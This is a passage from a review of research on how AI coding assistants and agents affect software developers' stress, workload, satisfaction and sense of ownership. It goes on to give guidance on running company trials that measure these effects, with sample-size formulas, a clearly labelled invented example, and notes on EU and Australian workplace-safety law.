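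### Why the engineers were hit hardest

The researchers counted how many people in each role mentioned each cost at least once as their own experience.

| Cost | Engineers (10) | Architects (3) | Testers (3) | Senior managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability anxiety | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heavier mental workload | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Disrupted craft identity | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss of meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
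| Uncertainty | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Alami and colleagues suggest that the harms are greatest where AI takes over the work in which people exercise their skill and judgement, which for engineers is writing code, while AI mostly adds to what architects and testers do. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the table includes only three architects and three testers, too few to test it.

Even ten out of ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interviewers asked about concerns, and their follow-up questions included how it felt to be responsible for code the engineer had not written. Most engineers would probably mention some worry in reply. The study set out to find costs, so it has no matching count of benefits. All the participants volunteered through the director of the AI programme, who was herself one of the 21 and knew who the others were, which might have made some of them more guarded.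 Engineers early in their careers, who have less of an established craft to lose, might describe the change differently.

Disrupted identity and lost meaning are hard to tell apart. All ten engineers reported both, and the paper quotes the lead engineer's remark about who he was as evidence of each. Mental workload is easier to separate, because three engineers described a loss of meaning without describing a heavier mental load. This fits self-determination theory better than the demands-resources model, although three people are too few to decide between the two.

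### Managing, mitigating and absorbing

People at SoftHouse dealt with the downsides of using AI in three ways, which the researchers call managing, mitigating and absorbing. Managing means still using AI but keeping control of it. Engineers reviewed an agent's plan before letting it start, delegated simpler tasks first, and tested the existing code before accepting changes to it.

Mitigating means limiting one's exposure to the downside. One engineer removed sensitive data before using a cloud-based tool. The lead engineer started each day coding by hand because "if you don't use it, you lose it". Some people also changed how they thought of the job. For example, a test engineer described it as "delivering software, not delivering code".

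Absorbing a loss means carrying on without being able to repair it. One engineer said that no longer enjoying coding was "not a nice feeling", and some people looked for that enjoyment outside paid work. Asked how he dealt with the extra mental burden, the lead engineer answered, "I don't. I just keep going." He also had his morning coding routine, so one person can mitigate some losses and absorb others.

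Most of these responses depend on autonomy. An engineer can spend part of the morning coding by hand only if nobody objects, and an employer that tracks the share of code written by agents might well do so. Alami and colleagues note that managing and mitigating may be harder where a company prescribes how people use AI. This suggests how autonomy could protect people from strain, which the burnout survey by Feng and colleagues assumed but did not test. The interviews took place at one stage of the programme, so they can't show whether those who "just keep going" will burn out later.

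### Six things developers want measured

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commit*, asked developers at the bank BNY Mellon how to judge a coding assistant's effect on productivity. They began with a company survey about GitHub Copilot, which 2,989 engineers answered. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but about 60% estimated that it saved them less than an hour a week.

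Satisfaction and time saved correlated at only 0.34, so one explains about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they saved half an hour a week or less, and more than 100 were neutral or dissatisfied although they saved over two hours. The engineers estimated the savings themselves, and since developers estimate time badly, the true correlation could be weaker or stronger. Either way, a bank that looked only at hours saved would misjudge many of its engineers' satisfaction with the tool.

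To find out what else mattered, the researchers interviewed 11 people with access to Copilot: three early in their careers, five in mid-career and three managers. They identified six factors, which the table compares with the technical scores.

| Factor | What interviewees described | Does a technical score capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Solving problems without interrupting colleagues or searching Stack Overflow | No |
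| Frustration and cognitive load | Asking the same thing four or five times to get a correct answer | No |
| Speed and quality of finished tasks | Finishing in three days what used to take five, on work that matters to the company | In part: pass@k shows whether code passes its tests |
| Ease of peer review | Spending extra time fixing code that juniors had optimised for the wrong things | In part: a few newer scores rate how easy code is to review |
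| Technical expertise | New team members accepting code that works without learning why | No |
| Ownership of work | Feeling like the author of the code and accountable for it | No |

Four of the six therefore have no technical score. Chen and colleagues add that self-sufficiency, expertise and ownership are missing from both the SPACE framework and DORA's measures of how quickly and reliably teams release software. A team could use all of these measures without learning whether its developers understand their own product.

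On average, a higher pass@1 should mean fewer repeated prompts and so less frustration. Ownership and expertise may decline, however, because a better assistant can write more of the code and leave the developer less to work out.

An experiment supports the managers' concern about expertise. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, Anthropic researchers had software engineers solve a task using an unfamiliar library, some with AI and some without. The AI group was slightly faster, a difference that could be chance, but scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Engineers who asked the AI questions generally scored higher than those who only had it write code. Unlike the interviews, the experiment had a comparison group, but a single session can't show whether such gaps add up over a career.

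Ownership also has a practical side. One BNY developer explained that when software fails in production, the person who wrote most of it knows where to look. Several others valued the experience itself, saying there was "nothing like doing it yourself".

Developers who become more self-sufficient may leave their colleagues with less support. One developer at the bank compared Copilot to a co-worker. Asking Copilot is pleasant for the developer, but real co-workers then get fewer questions. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said they talked through technical problems with colleagues less often when they worked with AI. Guizani and colleagues were concerned about this loss of team support, which an evaluator who measured only self-sufficiency would record as a gain.

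The BNY interviews covered one tool at one bank and left out agents. The interviewers showed participants sample measures from earlier research, so some of the factors may partly reflect those examples. Eleven interviews are enough to list factors like these, but not to rank them by importance.

### More work in the same day

Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley studied how AI affects the amount of work people do, and described the results in *Harvard Business Review* in February 2026. Ye told Counts in an interview for the university that they had not started with a hypothesis about whether AI increases or reduces work. Over eight months, Ye regularly visited an American technology company with about 200 employees, where she sat in on meetings and watched how people moved between tasks. She also conducted more than 40 interviews with staff in engineering,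 product, design, research and operations. The company did not require anyone to use AI.

Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. The change took three main forms.

- People took on work that would once have belonged to someone else or that nobody would have attempted. Product managers began writing code, according to ACS's *AI is making us work harder not better*, and engineers found themselves helping colleagues to finish software they had half-built with AI.
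- Work filled the pauses in the day. Because starting a task took only a prompt, people sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening.
- People kept several things going at once, with AI running in the background while they reviewed code or attended a meeting.

Ye describes a cycle that can develop when people who can do more produce more. Colleagues and managers come to expect the extra output, which puts pressure on everyone to take on still more. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*, quotes an employee who had expected AI to save time: "You just work the same amount or even more."

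Ye was most surprised by how differently people described the moments of working with AI and their jobs as a whole. While prompting and experimenting, they felt momentum and new ability. Looking back over a longer period, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. The SAP developers, by contrast, had been more positive about AI in general than about single tasks, but they were rating effort, while Ye also asked people how they felt at the end of the day.

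Observation can catch work that questionnaires miss. A person who sends a prompt over lunch may not think of it as work and so may not report it, but someone sitting nearby can see it. The research is still in progress, though, and covers one company with no comparison group. A growing business or a shortage of staff could also have made people busier over those eight months.

Activity records from more companies show a similar pattern. In late 2025, Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported on more than 500 developers. According to Scientific American, they merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more commits outside their normal hours. The report does not prove that AI caused either change. If total commits grew as fast as merged pull requests, the share made out of hours would have fallen slightly. An agent can also make commits while its user is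 asleep. The company's chief executive, Lauren Peate, thinks developers did work extra hours, because they told interviewers that they felt pressure to get more done.

Some developers work longer without any pressure from a manager. The programmer and blogger Steve Yegge, a strong supporter of AI coding, told LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, that AI tools can "woo you into staying at your computer longer than you should". He has called AI-assisted coding "genuinely addictive" and described suddenly falling asleep after long sessions. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) describes a self-experiment in which one of the researchers used agents for a sustained period and reported obsessive use, physical strain and less attention to personal relationships. Two enthusiasts' accounts can't establish how common this is, but they show that overwork can accompany high satisfaction,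 so a satisfied survey response doesn't rule it out.

### Supervising several agents at once

Running several agents in parallel is the most intense form of the overlapping work that Ye observed. The 14 experienced users whom Long and colleagues interviewed did about 45% of their coding this way, and mostly started in order to fill the time spent waiting for a single agent. One recalled the old joke about programmers relaxing while their code compiles, but said that with five or six agents running he was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Waiting for an agent can be boring, but it also gives developers a break, which they lose when they run a second or third.

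All 14 developers described extra work in coordinating and monitoring the agents. They had to divide the work so that two agents would not change the same file, and one found that repairing overlapping changes could take longer than doing the tasks in sequence. They also forgot things, and seven kept written logs of their sessions to compensate. One developer, after concentrating on one window, could not remember or find what they had told Copilot to do in another.

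An agent's question could interrupt a developer who was working on something else, but developers also missed many questions and later found an agent stuck waiting for an answer. Some blamed themselves for the delay, and one called it "wasting my agent's time". Several mentioned fatigue. A developer who felt "like a quarterback across three sessions" found the work "a little more tiring", and another said that switching between features would leave your brain "fried quickly".

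Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, to relieve this burden. It plans which tasks can safely run together, logs each session and shows on a single screen which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects, one with the tool and one without, for 20 minutes each. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran about one more agent at peak. They also reported less switching and less effort keeping track. Fourteen of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup.

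However, their sense of control did not improve significantly, nor did their sense of success when they stepped in to redirect an agent. A developer can know that an agent has finished without knowing whether its code is right. Participants in the experiment also did not have to review or merge code, which is much of the hardest part of supervision. A manager who saw only the 63% might give each developer another agent to supervise, adding to the work that the tool doesn't make easier.

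In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved some kinds of agent action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because heavy users are more likely both to hear about such problems and to tire of approval requests. Many respondents said they would give agents more freedom if they could limit, see and undo the agents' actions. All three would give developers more control without requiring attention to every step.

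### Developers who find the work more satisfying

AI can make work more rewarding when it lets people do something they could not do before. An architect at SoftHouse who could now build prototypes himself said, "I suddenly had a developer in my back pocket". Yet he also felt that AI was taking away "all the fun parts" and called himself "a prompt monkey".

A test engineer at the same company had fewer reservations. She used AI to find gaps in her tests and said, "I really like working with it." She still judged whether the software worked, which was the part of the job she cared about. If the researchers' explanation is right, a developer who enjoys solving customers' problems should be happier with an agent than one who enjoys writing code, even if they have the same job title.

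JetBrains' survey of its own staff also found examples of new work. Agarwal and colleagues analysed 44 things people said they had done in the past month only because an agent existed. Of these, 36% involved unfamiliar code, languages or technical areas, and a quarter were tasks that people would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. Only one would have happened anyway, just more slowly. One person had used an agent on a problem that would have taken weeks, so the team "would never have picked it up".

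This resembles the widening of people's jobs that Ye found at the company she studied, which eventually left some employees stretched. Whether developers see it as an opportunity or a burden may depend on whether they chose the extra task and whether other work was taken away to make room for it. Among JetBrains staff who used agents in technical jobs, 51% said agents had lowered their cognitive load and 31% said agents had raised it.

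## How to add human measures to the evaluation of a coding assistant

Agents relieved some of JetBrains' staff and burdened others, so a company choosing an assistant cannot tell from another firm's results how the assistant will affect its own developers. It can find out by running a trial that includes questionnaires alongside the technical scores. Most of the work is deciding, before the trial starts, what to ask and whom to compare.

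### Choosing outcomes and questionnaires

An evaluator should pick two or three main outcomes based on what the tool is likely to do, because measuring every outcome would tire the developers who answer the questions. With an agent, the obvious concerns are the load of supervising it and the stress of being responsible for its code. If the company plans to make the tool compulsory, autonomy matters too. The survey should also include one question each on ownership and self-sufficiency, two of the six factors that Chen and colleagues identified at BNY Mellon.

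Psychologists have already tested questionnaires for all the main outcomes, which saves a company from inventing its own.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | NASA-TLX, unweighted | 6 | The total can stay level while effort falls and frustration rises |
| Flow | Flow Short Scale | 10 | Answering it interrupts flow |
| Stress, past month | Perceived Stress Scale | 10 | Covers home life as well as work |
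| Stress, this week | Single question from Finnish occupational health researchers | 1 | One careless answer changes the whole score |
| Job satisfaction | Michigan job satisfaction scale | 3 | Pay, managers and layoffs also affect it |
| Autonomy | Autonomy part of the Work Design Questionnaire | 9 | Does not ask who chose the tool |
| Burnout | Burnout Assessment Tool, short version | 12 | Burnout changes too slowly for a short trial |
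| Commitment to the employer | Meyer and Allen's affective commitment scale | 6 | Fear of layoffs can lower it whatever the tool does |
| Commitment to a task | Klein and colleagues' target-free scale | 4 | People like to describe themselves as dedicated |

Most researchers have measured burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, but the newer Burnout Assessment Tool has a shorter version, which cuts the original 23 questions to 12 (Hadžibajramović, Schaufeli and De Witte, *Shortening of the Burnout Assessment Tool (BAT)*, 2022). In English (Schaufeli, De Witte and Desart, *Burnout Assessment Tool*, 2019), people rate statements such as "I have trouble concentrating" on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". The *Burnout Assessment Tool User Manual* explains how to average the answers and compare them with norms for Flemish and Dutch employees. The short version has no question about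 whether the workload is manageable, so it avoids the overlap between workload and burnout in the survey by Feng and colleagues. Its cut-off scores for severe complaints come from the Netherlands, Flanders and Finland, and may not suit other countries.

The nine autonomy questions cover timing, methods and decisions. An evaluator should also ask whether people feel obliged to use AI, as DORA does, because a developer can have plenty of say over everything except whether to use the tool.

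Commitment has two meanings, and each needs its own scale. Meyer and Allen's scale measures emotional attachment to an employer. Klein's scale has a blank for whatever the person may be committed to, so a researcher can ask about "finding the cause of this fault". The researcher can then check the answer against the time the developer spends on a hard fault before accepting a quick patch.

The scales for monthly stress, job satisfaction, autonomy, burnout and commitment to the employer have 40 questions in total, which would take perhaps ten minutes once a quarter. The survey by Feng and colleagues had 17 rated statements as well as background and open questions, and took five to eight minutes.

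Questions about the tool itself need to let developers report harm, unlike the agree-or-disagree statements that Wittig and colleagues criticised. A scale from "much worse" to "much better" does this without extra effort.

### Google's reusable surveys and task

In *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools*, Paradis, Murillo and colleagues at Google (2025) published a set of components that other companies can reuse. They argued that companies had concentrated on the quality of the model because they lacked standard measures of developers' experience. In their trial, developers completed three activities by themselves in at most four hours.

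1. Developers answered a questionnaire about their experience and their attitudes to AI, then looked through documentation and demonstrations of three AI features. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with or without AI.
2. Everyone did the same coding task, which was to write a service that receives log messages from a fictional product and stores them in a file.
3. Developers answered questions about the task. Those who had worked with AI also filled in a short survey for each feature they had used.

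The researchers tested the questions by asking engineers to read each one aloud, put it in their own words and explain how they reached their answer. Nine engineers, some of them non-native English speakers, tested the questions about the task and features, and eight tested those about background and attitudes. Some questions published by other organisations turned out to be vague or to ask two things at once. The researchers also rejected published questions that invited a positive answer, such as whether AI tools will help reduce a person's workload.

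They wanted a task that resembled ordinary work and required writing, building and testing. The first version was too long, so they revised it until three developers in a row finished within an hour and a half without help, which took eight sessions.

Two of the questions go beyond the usual ones about speed and accuracy. One asks how a feature affected the developer's ability to stay focused, with answers from "very positively" to "very negatively". The other asks whether the developer had too much control, too little or the right amount. The best answer to the second question is in the middle, so an average is misleading. If half the developers had too much control and half too little, the average would look as if everyone had the right amount.

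Only the developers with AI answered the satisfaction question, and they compared their satisfaction with how they remembered working without AI, so the random assignment did not make the comparison fair. Later studies can fix this by asking both groups how satisfied they were with their tools during the task.

The surveys follow a single session and have no questions on stress or burnout, so a company would have to add those. It would probably also need a new task, since an agent of late 2026 might write the logging service in minutes. Paradis and colleagues spent almost a year on the project and estimate that a trial like theirs needs more than 100 participants. A company that borrows their questions avoids much of that work and can compare its answers with Google's.

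### A procedure for a company trial

Google's trial measured a few hours' work. To learn about stress and autonomy, a company needs to follow developers in their own jobs for at least three months.

1. Write down the main outcomes and the rule for deciding before collecting any data. Otherwise, whoever already likes the tool can pick the measures that favour it.
2. Take a baseline. For four weeks before the rollout, everyone answers the same questions that they will answer later. The baseline should also record experience as a developer, experience with AI and the difficulty of the work, the three factors that Wittig and colleagues found researchers most often used to explain differing results.
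3. Give access in random order by team. Half of the teams, drawn by lot, get the new tool immediately, and the rest keep their current assistant and get the new one after a quarter.
4. Ask after tasks. Twice a week, at random, each developer fills in NASA-TLX for a task they have just finished. They also rate how hard they expected it to be before they started.
5. Ask every week and every quarter. A weekly form has three questions: how stressed the person felt, how many hours they spent supervising the assistant, and how many hours they worked outside their normal day. The longer scales come once a quarter.
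6. Compare the answers with the technical scores. The evaluator runs both tools on a few hundred of the company's own past issues and works out the pass rate for each type of task.

Random order in step 3 matters because teams that volunteer to go first are usually the most enthusiastic. Requiring developers to work without AI undermined METR's second trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR considered assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole study, but expected more people to refuse. A company can largely avoid this problem by letting the waiting teams keep their current tool, but the trial then compares the new tool only with the old one.

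The trial should randomly assign whole teams rather than individual developers, because developers review each other's code. If one team member has an agent and another does not, the second may spend the week reviewing the first one's changes, and the trial would record the extra strain in the group without the agent.

Trials of this kind are practical in a large company. Butler enrolled over 200 engineers in the 2024 trial of GitHub Copilot and surveyed their beliefs about AI beforehand. Asking about expectations is useful because an evaluator can later check whether the ratings merely repeat them.

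The rating of expected difficulty in step 4 helps separate two explanations that the diaries Brandebusemeyer and colleagues collected at SAP could not distinguish: the tool was demanding, or developers had saved it for demanding tasks. Developers should also note which feature they used, because *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* found that completion and chat can produce different workloads.

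METR also found that developers struggled to report how long they spent on a task when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Logs can record when a task starts and ends, but the time the developer spends on it needs a separate entry.

Step 6 splits each tool's pass rate by type of task so that you can compare accuracy with how tiring developers find each type. Suppose an agent passes 90% of test-writing tasks and 50% of bug fixes, but developers find both equally tiring. Accuracy is then probably not what tires them, so a more accurate model would not make the work much less tiring.

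### How many developers a trial needs

A difference of 0.3 standard deviations is a reasonable target for a trial of this kind. On the Perceived Stress Scale, which runs from 0 to 40, a typical standard deviation is about six points, so the target is about 1.8 points. That is roughly the change if everyone answers two of the ten questions one step worse, such as "sometimes" instead of "almost never".

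The rule of 16 ÷ *d*² for the number of people in each group is a rounded form of

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a true difference. With *d* at 0.3, the formula gives 15.68 ÷ 0.09, or about 175 people per group.

Drawing lots by team raises the number. Teammates share a manager and deadlines, so their stress scores resemble each other, and an eighth member of a team adds less new information than a stranger would. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the multiplier is

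1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35

which brings the figure to about 236 people, or 30 teams, in each group. Few companies have 60 teams to spare.

Adjusting for baseline scores, taken before the trial, reduces the required sample again. If those scores correlate at *r* with people's later scores, the adjustment multiplies the sample by roughly 1 − r². With *r* at 0.7 the multiplier is 0.51, so 120 people per group would be enough. That is 15 teams in each group, which a medium-sized company could provide.

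Dropout further increases the number of people needed. In the study by Vella and Blincoe, two in five engineers did not answer the second questionnaire. At that rate, a company would have to start with 200 people per group to finish with 120. If strained developers are more likely to stop answering, recruiting more people won't remove the bias, so the evaluator should check whether those who dropped out had reported more stress in their last weekly forms.

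### What a smaller firm can do

A firm with 40 developers would have 20 people in each group and could detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations, even before allowing for teams. It can do better by comparing each person with themselves. Every team uses both tools for a month each, with the order drawn by lot, and the evaluator discards the first week of each month while people adjust. The total number of people needed is then about

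n = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

With *r* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.3, the study needs 53 people. The firm with 40 developers could detect a difference as small as 0.34, but that minimum would be somewhat larger if teammates' scores rise and fall together.

This design suits measures of workload, flow and weekly stress, but not burnout. It can also fail if the tool has lasting effects on people. After a month with an agent, a team may return to its old assistant with weaker skills or less patience, which would make the old assistant look worse than it is.

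With 12 developers, even this design could detect only differences of about 0.6 or more, so a statistical comparison is the wrong method. The firm would learn more by interviewing everyone before the change, after a month and after six months, using the same few questions each time. It can still use the published questionnaires as prompts and ask people to explain any answers that have changed.

### When the results conflict

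Some measures seem to conflict only because they measure different things. For example, if developers feel faster but the logs show no change in speed, the evaluator can rely on the logs for time. If ratings after single tasks improve while weekly stress rises, developers may be doing more tasks.

The most important conflict is between a tool's technical merits and its effect on people. The following example shows how different rules can settle it. An invented company has 256 developers in 32 teams of eight. For 12 weeks, 16 teams use a new coding agent and the other 16 keep the current assistant. All the figures below are made up, and the stress interval accounts for the grouping of developers into teams and for a baseline correlation of 0.7.

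| Measure | Current assistant | New agent | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past issues solved | 62% | 74% | +12 points |
| Workload after tasks (0–100) | 46 | 41 | −5 (−9 to −1) |
| Stress (0–40) | 16.0 | 17.5 | +1.5 (0.3 to 2.7) |
| Autonomy (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.7 | −0.1 (−0.2 to 0.0) |
| Burnout (1–5) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 (−0.1 to 0.1) |

A single composite score would rank the agent above the current assistant. To combine tests with stress, the company could convert stress into a "calm" score out of 100, which is 60 for the current assistant and 56.25 for the agent. With equal weights, the current assistant scores 61 and the agent 65.1. The current assistant would score higher only if calm had more than 76% of the weight. The formula also lets enough passing tests offset any amount of strain. At equal weights, the 12-point gain in issues solved would offset a rise in stress of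 up to 4.8 points, or 0.8 standard deviations. Composites such as the Human-Centric Composite Score are convenient for ranking many models quickly, but a company shouldn't use one to decide how much strain its staff must accept.

Showing the scores separately, side by side, keeps the conflict between them visible. The table suggests that each task feels lighter with the agent but the month as a whole is more stressful, which a composite score would have hidden. The company would want to know whether developers were doing more tasks, whether they worked longer hours, and how much time they spent supervising the agent. The drawback is that the table doesn't settle the decision, because a director who wants the agent can point to the first two rows and a developer who dislikes it can point to the third.

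A limit on how much strain may rise does produce a decision. Medical researchers call such a limit a non-inferiority margin, and use it to check that a new drug is not unacceptably worse than the existing one. Before the trial, the company's managers and its developers' representatives agree on a limit of 1.8 points for the rise in stress. The agent passes only if the whole 95% interval for the rise lies below that limit. The interval runs from 0.3 to 2.7, so the agent fails even though it solves more issues.

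Failing does not prove harm, because the true rise could still be as small as 0.3. If the entire interval had been above the limit of 1.8, the company should have rejected the agent in its current form. Because the interval includes the limit, it is sensible to delay the full rollout, look for the cause and collect more data.

The limit also guards against the common mistake of treating a nonsignificant result as evidence that stress did not rise. Suppose a firm had tested the agent on 20 developers and found a one-point rise in stress, with an interval from −3 to 5. It could truthfully report no significant rise, but the agent would still fail because a trial that small cannot rule out a large one.

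Limits also have weaknesses. No formula supplies the figure, so someone has to choose it. A company that applies the limit to each new tool could let stress rise by nearly 1.8 points every time, so it should compare each tool with the original baseline as well as with the previous tool. The average can also stay under the limit while a minority suffers, as may have happened among the engineers Vella and Blincoe followed. A second limit, on the share of people whose stress rises sharply, would cover that case.

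For most companies, the best way to combine the measures is to set a limit on stress, and on burnout if the trial is long enough to measure it, and to report the other scores side by side to explain the result. Companies can then compare the tools that stay under the limits on technical merit.

### Objections to measuring wellbeing

The most common objection is that self-reports are unreliable, and there is good evidence for this. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which most participants preferred Copilot even though it improved neither their speed nor their success, and they also cite the open-source developers who misjudged their own speed. They mention research in which some developers felt guilt and self-doubt about relying on AI, which could lead people to underreport how much they use it.

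But these errors mostly concern speed, which a clock can measure better. No comparable instrument exists for exhaustion or satisfaction. Wristbands added almost nothing to the SAP developers' own ratings, and the detection-response task would be a nuisance in an office. Random assignment also reduces the problem, because harsh raters should be equally common in both groups. It does not remove the effect of enthusiasm for a new tool, which is one reason to keep asking developers for longer than a few weeks.

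Staff may also fear, with reason, that a wellbeing survey is a form of surveillance. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026) warns that knowing about surveillance can itself lead to fatigue and more intense work, and that employers may use legitimate monitoring for invasive or punitive purposes. An evaluation that tracks developers' stress too closely could therefore increase that stress.

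The company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the management line, such as a university or an occupational health service, collect the answers. Each person can make up a private code that links their answers over time without revealing their name. Managers should see results only for each of the two trial groups as a whole, because one unusual answer can identify a person in a team of eight. Taking part should be voluntary. With these protections, nobody can match a person's answers to their tool logs, but developers could choose separately to allow that link.

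Another objection is that people will game any measure that becomes a target. A manager whose bonus depends on low stress scores may press the team to give cheerful answers, and developers who want to block a tool may exaggerate their strain. The company should use the scores only to decide about the tool and keep them out of bonuses, appraisals and team rankings. It can also compare the answers with records that are harder to fake all at once, such as sick leave, resignations and weekend work. These steps won't produce honest answers if staff expect the trial to end in layoffs, so in that case the evaluator should first settle whether jobs will be cut.

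Tools also change faster than studies finish. A vendor may replace the model halfway through a 12-week trial, and a study of burnout will nearly always describe an older tool. Freezing the version for a quarter helps where the vendor allows it. Where it doesn't, the evaluator can record the date of each update and look for a jump in the weekly answers. The questionnaires don't need to change when the tool does, so a company that keeps asking the same questions can compare each new version with earlier ones. Google's team said it built its reusable parts partly to allow comparison over time. Some findings will also still apply after an update. For example, if developers are tired because they review too much code, a model that writes code faster is unlikely to make them less tired.

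### Separating the tool from its managers

The hardest objection to human measures is that the strain may come from management rather than the agent. A developer whose targets double when the agent arrives will report more stress, even if the agent is excellent. The European Commission's research centre (JRC) and the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA) recommend that risk assessments consider both the technology and the organisation around it.

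An evaluator can add the four statements on organisational pressure from Feng and colleagues to a questionnaire and check whether stress rose mainly where pressure rose. This takes little effort but gives only a partial answer. Managers may have raised the pressure because the tool was fast, and adjusting for pressure in the statistics would then remove part of the tool's real effect.

A second random assignment separates the two more cleanly. In the invented company, half of the teams in each group received a written promise that their delivery targets and staffing would stay the same for the quarter, and the other half were managed as usual. Each of the four combinations had eight teams. Because the company was assigning protection, it did not have to put extra pressure on anyone.

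| Average stress (0–40) | Usual management | Targets frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Current assistant | 16.2 | 15.8 |
| New agent | 19.0 | 16.0 |
| Rise with the agent | 2.8 | 0.2 |

Averaged over the two columns, the agent raised stress by 1.5 points, as in the main comparison. But nearly all of the rise occurred where managers were free to change the targets. The two rises differ by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 5.0, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain. A trial large enough to measure a tool's average effect will usually be too small to measure such a difference precisely.

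With frozen targets, the interval for the agent's effect runs from −1.5 to 1.9 points. Its upper end is just over the limit of 1.8 because the interval is based on only half of the teams. The company would have little reason to go back to the old assistant. It could reasonably extend the frozen targets to all the teams with the agent and measure again after another quarter.

The company still can't ignore the stress of the teams under usual management, because developers experience the tool and the targets together. If managers won't freeze the targets, 2.8 points is the better estimate of the rollout's effect on developers. Separating the effects of the tool and the targets lets the company see what to fix.

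### Legal duties to assess the risk

Some of this work is already a legal duty for many employers. *Council Directive 89/391/EEC* (Council of the European Communities, 1989), which EU member states carry out through their own laws, requires employers to evaluate risks to workers' safety and health, including when choosing work equipment. When employers plan and introduce new technologies, they must consult workers or their representatives about the consequences for working conditions and health. They must also train workers when they introduce a new technology, during working hours and at no cost to the workers.

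The directive does not name stress or burnout, but OSHwiki, EU-OSHA's online workplace safety encyclopedia, says the directive's duties include managing psychosocial issues. According to Agence Europe, a draft European Parliament report finds the provisions on these risks not specific or binding enough. Estelle Ceulemans, who wrote the draft, wants to make assessing them mandatory. An employer could meet the directive's duties with an assessment simpler than a randomised trial, but the baseline, the consultation on limits and the quarterly questionnaires would be useful evidence that the employer had taken those duties seriously.

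Australian guidance is more explicit about AI. Safe Work Australia, which drafts model safety laws for the states and territories, says that employers should identify, assess, control and review the risks of AI in consultation with workers. One of its examples, which fits some developers' jobs today, is work that becomes less stimulating because more of it is reviewing AI output. Employers must also review their safeguards before a change that is likely to bring new risks, such as a software update. Designers of AI tools have safety duties under the model laws too, so vendors share responsibility with their customers.

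The New South Wales Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version that left the lower house, added a duty to ensure that the use of AI does not put workers' health and safety at risk. If a digital system allocates work, the employer would also have to consider whether this leads to excessive workloads, performance metrics or monitoring. This requirement could cover a system that assigns tasks to developers and their agents, but not a completion tool. According to the law firm Mallesons, parliament has since passed the bill with amendments, and most of it will take effect at least a month after the state regulator issues guidelines.
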